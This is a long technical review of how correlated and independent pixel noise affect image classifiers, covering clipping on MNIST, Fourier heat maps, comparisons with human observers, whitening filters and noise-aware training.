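With a fixed norm, the score always moves by 1.57. Half of these moves go towards the rival class, and all of that half cause an error when the margin is 1, but none do when it is 2. For the same classifier and average noise power, fixing the norm can therefore make the common offset look almost twice as harmful as it is, or not harmful at all. Physical disturbances such as supply-voltage fluctuations vary in strength, so matching the variance usually describes them better. A fixed norm is suited to testing how a classifier responds to a pattern of known size.

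Another variant scales each noise image to a fixed standard deviation, as Vashistha and colleagues did to keep their comparison across correlation levels strictly controlled. This standard deviation normally measures the spread around the image's own mean, so it is zero when the noise adds the same offset to every pixel, and the scaling would divide by zero. Less extreme noise can be scaled, but the results are distorted. With exponential correlations and ℓ = 10 on a 28 × 28 image, about 29% of the variance is in the mean brightness. Scaling the remaining 71% up to σ² also scales up the mean, which leaves each pixel with roughly 40% more variance than intended. This error grows with the correlation length, so it could be mistaken for an effect of correlation.

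### Clipping on a black background

Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, so clipping removes the negative noise there, whereas photographs contain mostly intermediate brightness values. As long as σ is well below 1, the noise left on the zero pixels has a mean of σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, and a variance of (1/2 − 1/(2π))σ², about 0.34σ². Clipping therefore removes about two thirds of the intended variance and makes the background brighter.

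The brightening can affect a classifier more than the noise does. With the earlier weights of mean 0.01, noise with σ = 0.2, and an image in which 600 of the 784 pixels are black, clipping adds an average of 0.08 to each black pixel. This moves the score difference by about 0.48, almost half of a margin of 1. Before clipping, independent noise moved it by only 0.29 in a typical draw and not at all on average. The shift favours the correct class here because the weights have a positive sum, but it would favour the rival if the sum were negative.

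The mean and variance after clipping depend only on the noise at one pixel, so two Gaussian noises with matched variance still match in both afterwards. However, clipping weakens negative correlations more than positive ones. If the noise at two background pixels has a correlation of 0.72, clipping reduces it to 0.66, but a correlation of −0.72 shrinks to −0.40. Even perfectly opposed noise values end up with a correlation of only −0.47, because clipping removes the negative half of each opposing pair. Clipping therefore makes fine noise much less fine, moving some of its power to lower frequencies.

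When pixel values are clipped to the range from black to white, adding the same offset to every pixel reduces a digit's contrast. A negative offset dims the white strokes but leaves the background black, and a positive one brightens the background but can't make the strokes any whiter. As a result, even weights that sum to zero don't cancel the offset completely.

MNIST classifiers can be surprisingly fragile. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) reports that independent noise with a variance of 0.05 (σ = 0.22) reduced accuracy to about 18% on MNIST but only to about 63% on CIFAR images. Part of the reason may be that noise gives MNIST's plain black backgrounds a texture that the network never saw in training, whereas photographs have texture almost everywhere. The result also depends on the network and its training, since *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast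 Digital Light Projector* describes a significant drop at the much higher σ of 1.0.

Reducing the contrast of the clean image avoids most clipping. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) cut the contrast of photographs to 20% before adding noise with σ of up to 0.16. Relative to the image, noise with σ = 0.16 is then as strong as σ = 0.8 would be at full contrast. For MNIST, the digits would have to be dark grey and light grey instead of black and white, and the network would need training or at least rescaling for such images. A simpler check is to run the test twice, with and without clipping. If the ranking of the noises changes, clipping is responsible for at least part of the difference.

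### Fourier heat maps

Experiments by Yin and colleagues in 2019 are the main counterexample to the idea that correlated noise is always worse. They used two kinds of test. For the first, a Fourier heat map, they added a single wave pattern to each image and recorded how often the network erred. The pattern had a fixed norm and a random sign, and they perturbed each colour channel separately. They repeated this for every spatial frequency and plotted the error rates as a coloured square, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

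On CIFAR-10 they set the norm to 4, an average of 0.125 per pixel in a 32 × 32 image, and tested each wave on 1,000 images. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. They found the same pattern on ImageNet with a norm of 15.7, or about 0.07 per pixel. The centre cell of a heat map shows the effect of a uniform change in brightness, which is the common offset with a fixed size.

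They then trained one CIFAR-10 network on images with independent Gaussian noise and another by adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Compared with ordinary training, both methods made the network much more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. ImageNet networks trained with Gaussian noise showed the same trade-off. According to Yin and colleagues, such training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, so noise that disturbs the coarse patterns does more harm.

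The second test used random noise instead of single waves. The researchers filtered independent noise to keep only a square block of low or high frequencies. They scaled it to a norm of 8 in each colour channel, or 0.25 per pixel, and added it to the CIFAR-10 test images. With the narrowest low-frequency block, three frequencies wide, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either specially trained network. With high-frequency noise, both specially trained networks did far better than the ordinary one.

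Part of the low-frequency difference already existed on clean images, where the error rates were 3.7% for the ordinary network, 6.3% for the noise-trained one and 12.8% for the adversarially trained one. Because the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one even without noise, the ratio of their error rates under noise alone is weak evidence of the noise's effect. The comparison with the noise-trained network is more informative, because the ordinary network's advantage grew from a factor of 1.7 on clean images to more than 2 with noise. Reporting each network's loss from its own clean accuracy would separate the effect of noise from the initial difference. Another solution is to test only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, as *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* did for its heat maps.

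Fixing the norm also removes the occasional very strong disturbances. The narrowest low-frequency noise mixes only nine independent patterns per channel, so without the scaling its squared norm would vary by about 47% from image to image. If low-frequency noise of typical strength is too weak to flip most labels, as the ordinary network's results suggest, those strong disturbances would cause many of the errors, and removing them makes the noise look milder than it would at matched variance. This affects comparisons between low-frequency and high-frequency noise more than comparisons between networks, since the noise was made in the same way for all three networks.

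### Do the heat maps apply to digits?

The robustness at low frequencies may be specific to photographs of objects. Using the same heat-map test, again with a norm of 4, *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* found that a network for house numbers was sensitive only to low-frequency noise. The useful information in those images is mostly coarse, and the network kept its accuracy longer when the researchers removed fine detail than when they removed coarse structure. The CIFAR-10 network used information from across the spectrum. The two networks also had different architectures, so the datasets may not explain the whole difference.

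Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, avoided this problem by using the same basic architecture, ResNet50, for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the house numbers. They took the Fourier transform of the input gradient, which gives the sensitivity to all frequencies in one calculation, instead of adding waves and counting errors. Averaged over 1,000 images, the sensitivity depended on the dataset as well as the training method and, in further comparisons, the architecture.

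The gradient method is fast, but it leaves out frequency zero, so it can't detect sensitivity to a common offset. It also gives only the share of the total sensitivity in each ring of frequencies around the centre. Two networks can therefore have identical shares even if one is ten times more sensitive than the other, and outer rings tend to have larger shares because they contain more frequencies. Predicting errors under a particular noise requires the unscaled gradient, including its value at frequency zero, and the margin.

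### People and networks under the same noise

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared independent and correlated noise and tested people on the same kinds of images. They used 800 greyscale ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bears, owls, teapots and jeeps. The independent noise was Gaussian. For the correlated noise, they combined the average spectrum of the photographs with random phases, which produced cloud-like patterns dominated by low frequencies.

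Each noisy image was w times the photograph plus (1 − w) times the noise, so w = 1 meant a clean image and w = 0 pure noise. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 16 categories. Eight convolutional networks, from AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152, all trained on standard ImageNet photographs, did the same task. The researchers estimated the threshold, the value of w at which accuracy reached 50%. A lower threshold means better performance. The table also gives the ratio (1 − w)/w, which is higher for observers who tolerate more noise.

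| Noise | People, threshold w | People, (1 − w)/w | Networks, threshold w | Networks, (1 − w)/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.255 | 2.9 | 0.535 | 0.87 |
| Correlated | 0.315 | 2.2 | 0.446 | 1.24 |

Correlated noise was harder than independent noise for people, but independent noise was harder for seven of the eight networks. People tolerated more of both than the networks did, about 3.4 times as much independent noise and about 1.8 times as much correlated noise. Jang and colleagues had not expected the networks to be so weak against independent noise, because averaging over neighbouring pixels would remove much of it. The standard networks evidently did not average in a useful way.

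The two noises did not have matched variance. Jang and colleagues acknowledged that they had not equalised power or local contrast, but argued that people and networks would still differ whatever the exact method. The thresholds support this argument. Ignoring clipping, which was modest here, changing the strength of the correlated noise would multiply both of its ratios in the table by the same factor. If its standard deviation was between 0.70 and 1.34 times that of the independent noise, matching the variances would not change which noise was more harmful to people or to networks. Outside that range, the order would reverse for one of the two, but independent noise would still be relatively worse for networks than for people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people and networks differ, and weaker evidence that independent noise harms networks more than correlated noise does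 at matched variance.

The researchers retrained VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on noisy images. Training at a single noise level improved its performance on noisy images but reduced its accuracy on clean ones, and adding clean images to the training set fixed this. A version trained on clean images and on images with both independent and correlated noise had lower thresholds than all 20 people and all eight original networks. Like people, it handled independent noise better than correlated noise. Training with only one kind of noise improved performance only on that kind.

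To find out where the change happened, they compared each layer's responses to clean and noisy versions of an image. In the standard network, both kinds of noise became more disruptive from layer to layer. After training, independent noise became steadily less disruptive in later layers, whereas the effect of correlated noise stayed almost the same across layers. This fits the earlier result about averaging, since later layers combine information from larger parts of the image. The first few layers became barely more robust, so the network had not just learned to blur its input.

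Subramanian and colleagues came closer to a comparison at matched variance. They gave 14 people and 76 networks, including vision transformers, a similar 16-category task with noise confined to one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. They used the same set of noise standard deviations in every band. For a linear score, this design measures the average sensitivity within each band. People were sensitive to noise over a range of about one octave. The range was wider for every network, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained network, so noise too coarse or too fine to affect people's answers could still make the networks misclassify images.

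This is consistent with the robustness that Yin and colleagues found at the lowest frequencies, because their narrowest noise contained no waves with more than one cycle across the image in either direction, while the lowest band in the later study was centred on 1.75 cycles. Noise can look smooth and still lie outside the small range in which photograph classifiers are robust. The estimates for individual networks are also rough, since with about 31 images for each combination of band and strength, an accuracy of 50% has a sampling error of about 9 percentage points.

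### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The networks in the 2019 and 2021 studies were all convolutional, and more recent work has applied similar tests to newer models. *FastDINOv2* (2025) used heat maps to examine a faster version of DINOv2, a method for training image models without labels. The faster version made fewer errors than the original in much of the low-frequency range but more at middle to high frequencies. Changing the training method thus still moves weaknesses from one frequency range to another, as it did in 2019.

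*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), a study of networks with many of their connections removed, reduced the CIFAR-10 heat map to three scores: one for low frequencies, one for high frequencies and an average over the whole map. The average would be a poor guide to the effect of smooth noise. Only 145 of the map's 1,024 cells (14%) are low-frequency by the study's definition, but smooth noise with ℓ = 3 would have roughly three quarters of its variance there. A better summary would weight each cell by the expected noise power at that frequency.

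*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran similar tests on models that answer questions about images. It added random noise from limited frequency bands to the images and recorded both how often the answer changed and the margin between the original answer and its strongest competitor. In a related test that removed frequencies instead of adding noise, the margin shrank gradually long before the answer changed. Recording margins as well as accuracy can therefore reveal damage while accuracy still looks normal.

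None of these studies compares classification accuracy on MNIST under independent and correlated pixel noise of equal variance, and as of October 2026 no other published experiment seems to do so. Vashistha and colleagues added both kinds of noise to MNIST images at equal strength, but they measured how well their method removed the noise. Semenova and Brunner measured classification accuracy on MNIST with correlated noise in the neurons, not in the images. The most relevant evidence may be the heat map for house numbers, which suggests that a digit classifier could be more vulnerable to smooth noise than a CIFAR-10 classifier. However, house numbers are colour photographs with varied backgrounds, while MNIST digits are bright strokes on black, and clipping alone can change the outcome on such images.

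## Filtering the noise before classification

Unlike independent noise, correlated noise in one pixel can be partly predicted from the noise in its neighbours. If two neighbouring pixels share much of their noise and one shows only blank background, a filter can use the background pixel to estimate most of the error in the other, then subtract it before the image reaches the classifier.

### The best linear classifier for a known Σ

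Suppose every image of a class is the same mean image plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and the mean images of two equally common classes differ by Δ, a vector of d pixel differences. Under a linear classifier with weights w, the mean scores of the two classes differ by wᵀΔ, and the noise gives each score a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The squared ratio of this difference to the standard deviation, S = (wᵀΔ)²/(wᵀΣw), measures how separable the classes are. With the threshold halfway between the mean scores, the margin of a mean image is half of wᵀΔ, so the flip-rate formula gives an error rate of Φ(−½√S).

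The obvious choice of weights is Δ itself, which amounts to comparing the image with a template of the difference. The separability is then

(ΔᵀΔ)² / (ΔᵀΣΔ).

Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, use this formula to judge how well a feature stands out in a CT scan. Template matching is the best linear method when the noise is independent. For correlated noise the best weights are Σ⁻¹Δ, and the separability rises to

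ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

*A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) obtains these weights by minimising the noise variance wᵀΣw while holding wᵀΔ at 1. This derivation does not require Gaussian noise, but the error rate and the stronger claim that no nonlinear classifier could do better depend on that assumption.

For example, two pixels may have noise with a correlation of 0.8 while only the first differs between the classes, so that Δ = (1, 0). The second pixel by itself carries no information about the class, and template matching ignores it, which gives a separability of 1/σ². The best weights, however, are proportional to (1, −0.8), which subtracts 0.8 times the second pixel from the first. This reduces the noise variance to (1 − 0.8²)σ² = 0.36σ² and raises the separability to 2.78/σ². At σ = 0.5, the error rate falls from 15.9% to 4.8%.

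Correlation doesn't always help, however. The table gives the separability, in units of 1/σ², for three class differences.

| Class difference Δ | Independent noise | Correlation 0.8, template matching | Correlation 0.8, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2.78 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 10 | 10 |

When the difference between the classes brightens both pixels, as in Δ = (1, 1), the shared noise looks just like that difference. Even the best classifier then does worse than under independent noise, and no filter can recover the loss. When the difference brightens one pixel and darkens the other, subtracting one pixel from the other cancels most of the noise and doubles the signal.

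For intermediate cases, let Δ = (1, a). A positive correlation ρ raises the best separability above its value for independent noise if ρ exceeds 2a/(1 + a²), and lowers it if ρ is smaller. At ρ = 0.8, correlation helps when a is below 0.5 or above 2 and hurts in between. The same effect occurs among neurons in the brain. According to *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways*, noise correlations reduce the information in a population when they have the same sign as the signal correlations and increase it when they have the opposite sign. In the two-pixel formula, however, a strong enough correlation of the same sign also helps, unless the two pixels carry equal signals.

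### Whitening

The best linear classifier is equivalent to whitening the image and then matching a template. Whitening multiplies the image by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is Σ⁻¹, which makes the noise components independent, each with variance 1. The class difference becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δ, and using it as the template gives a separability of ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ.

If the noise has the same statistics everywhere in the image, whitening divides the image's component at each spatial frequency k by √P(k), the square root of the noise power. The separability is then (1/d)∑ₖ|Δ̂(k)|²/P(k), where Δ̂ is the Fourier transform of Δ. A fine pattern with little signal can therefore still help separate the classes if there is even less noise at its frequencies.

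Whitening adds no information. It does not improve a linear classifier that already has the best weights for the noisy images, because those weights include the filter. Training on clean images does not favor such weights, so a filter can help a classifier trained that way.

It is unrealistic to assume that all clean images in a class are identical when the images show handwriting or clothing. If clean images of a class vary with covariance C, the best linear weights are (C + Σ)⁻¹Δ, so a filter based on Σ alone is no longer exactly right. *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-Based Image Denoising* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used a combined covariance of this kind for simulated medical scans whose backgrounds varied randomly.

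### Subtracting the mean

A much simpler filter subtracts the image's mean brightness from every pixel. Without clipping, this removes a common offset completely, and it is often close to the best linear filter. Suppose the noise combines independent errors of variance s² with a common offset of variance c². Inverting the covariance matrix shows that the best classifier subtracts a fraction dc²/(s² + dc²) of the mean, where d is the number of pixels. On MNIST-sized images, this fraction is 99.9% when c = s and falls to one half only when c = s/28.

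Filtering also removes any class difference in overall brightness. In the two-pixel case with Δ = (1, 1), no difference between the classes would remain. Digits lose less, because a 1 differs from a 0 in shape as well as in the amount of ink.

The filter also changes clean images, so the network must be trained with the filter applied. In the worked example with a mean weight of 0.01, subtracting the mean of an image whose pixel values sum to 100 lowers the score difference by 1, which is the whole margin. Adding a constant to the score difference can correct the average shift but not its variation from image to image.

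If some pixels never receive light from the scene, subtracting their mean instead keeps the overall brightness. The independent errors in r such pixels leave a new common offset with variance s²/r. With 100 dark pixels and s = 0.1, this offset has a standard deviation of 0.01, whatever the size of the original offset.

### High-pass and low-pass filters

A high-pass filter removes other coarse patterns as well as the mean. It suits smooth noise, but it also removes broad shapes and shading. A low-pass filter, such as a blur, suits independent noise and noise in which neighbouring values oppose each other. However, it also removes edges and texture, and it does little against smooth noise. Both filters are crude substitutes for whitening, because a sharp cut-off discards everything at the blocked frequencies, including any useful signal.

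Yin and colleagues trained networks with each kind of filter in front and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks that apply corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to standard test images at five levels of severity. The low-pass filter kept a central square of 15 × 15 frequencies out of 32 × 32 for CIFAR-10, and 45 × 45 out of 224 × 224 for ImageNet. The high-pass filter was far milder, keeping a square only one frequency narrower than the full spectrum and centred on the highest frequency. If the square was exactly centred, the filter removed the uniform grey level and all waves running exactly along the rows or columns, which is the same as removing the mean of every row and column.

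The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

| Images | CIFAR-10, no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet, no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 58.3 | 67.9 | 52.4 |
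| Brightness | 94.9 | 90.0 | 92.8 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the low-pass filter raised accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, including every type of noise and blur, and lowered it on brightness, contrast and fog. Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.0%. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on all 15, bringing the average down to 67.5%. On ImageNet-C, where the team tested 12 corruptions, the low-pass filter raised accuracy on eight and lowered it on brightness, contrast, fog and JPEG compression. The high-pass filter raised accuracy on contrast and fog and lowered it on the other ten.

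The high-pass filter failed against the noise in these benchmarks because that noise is independent from pixel to pixel. On CIFAR-10 the filter removes only 63 of 1,024 frequencies, so about 94% of independent noise remains, while the image loses some of its strongest components. The gains on ImageNet are indirect evidence that removing row and column means would help against smooth noise or stripes, because contrast loss and fog are coarse changes but not random additive noise. The losses on CIFAR-10 are a reason to test the filter on the dataset in question.

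### Estimating Σ from recordings

Full whitening requires an estimate of Σ, which usually comes from blank exposures, taken with the lens covered or pointed at a uniform surface. The estimate for each pair of pixels is the product of their deviations from the average exposure, averaged over all the exposures. Blank exposures miss noise that depends on the brightness of the scene. Repeated exposures of a fixed scene include this noise, and subtracting one exposure from another cancels the scene and leaves noise with covariance 2Σ. However, the subtraction also cancels any disturbance that lasts through both exposures, such as a slow drift in temperature, which makes the estimate too small.

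The recordings can also show whether correlation helps or harms a particular task. Shuffling each pixel's values independently across the exposures removes the correlations between pixels without changing any pixel's variance. *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* compares the separability of neural responses before and after this kind of shuffling.

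Whitening needs many noise recordings. According to Besson's review, whitening with K recordings of N pixels preserves, on average, a fraction (K − N + 2)/(K + 1) of the best possible separability. The formula is for complex-valued signals, but the average is the same for real pixel values. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 784 recordings preserve only 0.25% of the separability, 1,565 preserve half, and about 7,800 preserve 90%. Losing half would raise a 2.3% error rate to 7.9%.

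*Applying Self-Supervised Learning to Image Quality Assessment in Chest CT Imaging* gives a far stricter rule, that the number of recordings should be at least ten times the square of the number of pixels, which is more than 6 million for MNIST. Besson's formula does not support this rule, since ten times as many recordings as pixels already preserves 90%.

The smallest estimated variances cause the most trouble, because whitening divides by their square roots. If the estimate for one pattern is 100 times too small, whitening makes its noise ten times too large. To prevent this, Li and colleagues discarded patterns whose variance was below a set fraction of the largest, and chose the fraction by testing on separate images. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ has a similar effect.

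Assuming a simple structure reduces the number of recordings needed. A full Σ for MNIST has 307,720 distinct entries, a power spectrum has at most 784, and the exponential model has only two parameters, σ and ℓ. But the assumption can be wrong. Poludniowski and colleagues scanned a plastic model of an abdomen containing small iodine-filled cavities and calculated how detectable the cavities were, both from the power spectrum and directly from repeated scans. The two methods agreed closely for images with conventional reconstruction, but the power spectrum gave higher detectability for images that software had strongly denoised, probably because the noise no longer had the same statistics everywhere.

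### When the noise changes or the recordings contain signal

Even a perfect estimate can become harmful if the noise changes afterwards. In the two-pixel example, the weights (1, −0.8) give a separability of 2.78/σ² as long as the correlation stays at 0.8. If the correlation drops to zero, the filter subtracts unrelated noise and the separability falls to 0.61/σ². At a correlation of −0.8, it is 0.34/σ². Template matching gives 1/σ² whatever the correlation, so the filter is better only if the true correlation is above 0.4.

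Besson describes a similar problem when interference appears that was absent from the recordings. An exact filter might block it by chance, but an estimated one lets some through, and the loss grows with the strength of the interference.

Using ordinary noisy images instead of blank ones causes another error, because the noise estimate then includes part of the class difference. If each recording contains Δ multiplied by a random number of variance 1, and the best separability is 16, the fraction preserved with 7,800 recordings drops from 90% to about 35%. Unlimited recordings would remove this loss, since the extra term in the covariance does not change the direction of the best weights.

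### Denoising with a neural network

A denoising network learns its filter from pairs of noisy and clean images, without an explicit Σ. Li and colleagues tested such networks on simulated scans of 64 × 64 pixels, where the task was to detect a faint blob. Denoising made the images look much better, reducing the typical pixel error from 75.4 to 13.1 with a three-layer network and to 11.5 with a 13-layer one.

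Detection nevertheless got worse for all five main detection methods, which ranged from template matching to a deep network. For the best linear method and the deep network, it got worse as the denoiser got deeper. The denoisers had been trained to reduce the average pixel error, and a small faint blob contributes little to that average. Denoising did improve detection by a shallow network, which presumably had not learned to handle the noise on its own. These results show that a cleaner-looking image can be harder to classify, but they don't show how well a network removes correlated noise, because the noise was independent.

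### A border that reveals the noise

The two-pixel example used a blank pixel to correct its neighbour. Ahmadzadegan, Simidzija and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks can learn to utilize correlated auxiliary noise*, tested whether a classifier can learn this trick by training on noisy images. They surrounded each 28 × 28 Fashion-MNIST image with a border six pixels wide, which made a 40 × 40 panel with 816 border pixels, and prepared three versions of the dataset:

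- Set A had clean images and a clean border.
- Set B had noise on the image and a clean border.
- Set C had noise on both, and the border noise was correlated with the image noise.

They trained convolutional networks of the same design on each set. Accuracy fell from A to B, and they measured efficiency as the fraction of this loss that C recovered, (C − B)/(A − B). The networks for B also trained on noisy images and could already exploit correlations within the image, so the gain from B to C measures only what the border added.

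In *Learning to Utilize Correlated Auxiliary Noise*, Ahmadzadegan, Simidzija and colleagues (2020) made each noise panel by randomly mixing 25, 225 or 484 fixed patterns. In one series the patterns were sine waves, with smaller amplitudes for finer waves, so the noise was smooth. In the other, each pattern was a fixed panel of random pixel values. To avoid clipping, the team compressed the image's brightness range before adding noise, so an image with 50% noise occupied the range from 0.25 to 0.75.

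With sine-wave noise, the border helped more as the noise level rose. It helped most at a noise-to-signal ratio of about 14, where the image occupies only about a fifteenth of the brightness range. There, border noise raised the networks' accuracy from 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, to between about 40% and 90%. Accuracy was lower when the noise mixed more patterns. At low noise levels, the border helped little because most errors had other causes.

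With random patterns, the border barely helped. Ahmadzadegan and colleagues concluded that the correlations were too complex for the network to learn. But in both series, the 816 border pixels were more than enough to solve for the amplitudes of 484 known patterns and so calculate the noise on the image. An ordinary linear filter could do this after 484 blank exposures, which would normally be enough to reveal all the patterns. Apart from the effect of truncating extreme values, the filter should work well for the random patterns, where the network failed. It would be less reliable for the sine waves, because many of them look nearly alike within a narrow border.

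Real images would benefit less, because some of their noise is independent and a border cannot predict it. The James Webb Space Telescope's infrared detectors have such a border. *NSClean* (2023) describes a four-pixel-wide frame of reference pixels around the images from one instrument, used to track the detector's noise. Rauscher, Arendt and Fixsen (2017), in *Improved Reference Sampling and Subtraction*, subtracted the reference signals using frequency-dependent weights chosen to minimise the squared error. This lowered the noise variance only somewhat but made the correlated noise much less obvious. *Simple Improved Reference Subtraction for H4RG, H2RG, and H1RG Near-infrared Array Detectors* (2026) applies the same mathematics to archived images whose reference pixels are still available. Even after such corrections, the telescope's images contained some correlated noise, which the *NSClean*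 algorithm is designed to remove.

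## Training on images that carry the expected noise

Noise-aware training adds samples of the expected noise to the training images, so that ordinary training finds weights that give the right label despite the noise. It requires only these samples, whereas filtering requires an estimate of Σ or a separate denoising network.

### The algorithm

Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct label. Each time an image comes up, noise-aware training does the following:

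1. Draw a noise image with covariance Σ, either from a model or at random from a set of recordings.
2. If the strength of the noise varies in use, multiply the noise image by a randomly drawn factor.
3. Add the noise to the training image with probability q, and otherwise leave the image clean.
4. Clip the pixel values if the camera or software in actual use does so.
5. Compute the usual loss with the original label and update the weights.

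The noise should be new each time an image is shown, because a network can memorise a fixed noise pattern together with the label. Fixed noise also provides less information about Σ. With fixed noise, a linear classifier would in effect estimate Σ from one noise sample per training image. It would keep about 99% of the best possible separability with the 60,000 images of MNIST, but only about 61% with 2,000 images, according to Besson's formula for whitening.

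### Share, strength and timing

Adding noise to a small share of the training images can be enough to make a network robust to that noise. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with nine shares of noisy images, from 0 to 100%, and repeated each run ten times. One of their corruptions was salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. On test images with a fifth of their pixels corrupted this way, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. When 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy, that accuracy rose to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 91 to 92%. Training with Gaussian noise also gave most of its benefit when about 10% of the images were noisy, but at σ = 0.5, accuracy on clean images fell as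 the share grew.

This result would be surprising for a linear classifier trained with squared loss, for which only the average noise covariance matters. Adding noise to 10% of the images then has the same effect as adding noise with a tenth of the variance to all of them. The network probably did better because it could learn to process noisy and clean images differently, which is easy when the noise is conspicuous. Smooth noise looks more like image content and may be harder to recognise. The experiments used only independent noise and blur, so 10% is only a starting point for correlated noise.

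The best noise strength for training seems to be the strength expected in use. Tahmassebpur and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST images in which each pixel had a probability p of being replaced by a random value, and tested them at many other values of p. For each test level, accuracy was highest when the training level was about the same. If the test level was unknown, training at p ≈ 0.65 gave the best accuracy averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. This average weights nearly unrecognisable images as heavily as clean ones, so someone who expects mostly mild noise should train with less.

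Another way to handle unknown noise strength is to draw a different strength for each image. The range should include zero, or the training set should include clean images, because Jang and colleagues found that training at a single noise level lowered accuracy on clean images and that adding clean images to the training set restored it.

Training can also alternate between clean and noisy images. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, added noise to all training images in one of every five passes through the data. To keep the noisy passes from disrupting training, they scaled each noisy update to 0.4 times the average size of the updates in the last clean pass. They report better accuracy on both clean and corrupted images than with schedules that put all the noisy passes first or last.

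They trained one network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. In their other tests, they fine-tuned existing ImageNet networks, training them for a further 30 or 50 passes through the training data. The method helped in both cases. Someone who already has a good classifier can therefore try fine-tuning it with noise before training a new one, although these experiments also used only independent noise.

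### What the noise adds to the loss

A short calculation shows which weights noise-aware training favours. Let L(x) be the loss on a clean image x, and let H be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels. For small noise n,

L(x + n) ≈ L(x) + nᵀ∇L + ½ nᵀHn,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Averaged over noise with mean zero, the middle term vanishes. The average of nᵢnⱼ is Σᵢⱼ, so the last term becomes half the sum of HᵢⱼΣᵢⱼ over all pairs of pixels, which is ½ Tr(HΣ). Training on noisy images is therefore roughly equivalent to training on clean images with this extra penalty. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits the basic expansion to work by Bishop in 1995. For independent noise, the penalty is σ²/2 times the trace of H, and the off-diagonal cells of H play no part.

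To see what the penalty does, take a network with a single output f(x), a target value y and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Let g be the gradient of the output and F the matrix of its second derivatives. The average loss on noisy images is then approximately

(f(x) − y)² + gᵀΣg + (f(x) − y) Tr(FΣ).

The second term is the variance of the output noise, the same quantity that determines the flip rate. The third term can be positive or negative, but it disappears when the network fits its training data, as *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) explains for independent noise. That leaves a penalty on the gradient, weighted most heavily toward the patterns in which the noise is strongest. Wiemann and colleagues describe the effect of Gaussian noise as a penalty on the curvature of the loss, which is the same result because the curvature of the squared loss includes the squared gradient of the output.

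For a linear output, F is zero and the expansion is exact at any noise strength, so the average squared loss is the clean loss plus wᵀΣw.

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. With two classes and a linear score, the penalty is approximately ½p(1 − p)wᵀΣw, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor multiplying wᵀΣw is 0.125 for an image on the decision boundary and about 0.005 when p = 0.99, so the penalty mainly affects images that the noise could easily push into the wrong class. This approximation requires the noise in the score to be small. Strong noise can cause a large loss even on a confidently classified image.

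Clipping gives the noise a positive mean on black pixels and a negative mean on white pixels, so the term nᵀ∇L no longer averages to zero and remains in the expected loss. For salt-and-pepper noise, Wiemann and colleagues derive such a term, which is strongest at pixels that are already black or white. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so training on clipped noise also adapts the network to a brighter background and dimmer strokes.

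### Training finds the filter

With squared loss, the best linear weights depend on the covariance matrix of the training images. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) notes that independent noise of variance τ² adds τ²I to this matrix, where I is the identity matrix. Correlated noise with covariance Σ adds Σ instead. For two equally common classes whose clean images vary with covariance C, the trained weights are proportional to (C + Σ)⁻¹Δ, which are the best linear weights for noisy images. Training on enough noisy examples therefore finds these weights without the need to invert Σ.

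In the earlier two-pixel example with Δ = (1, 0), training on the correct noise gives the filter's weights, (1, −0.8). Training on independent noise of any strength gives the template, (1, 0), whose error rate at σ = 0.5 is more than three times the filter's.

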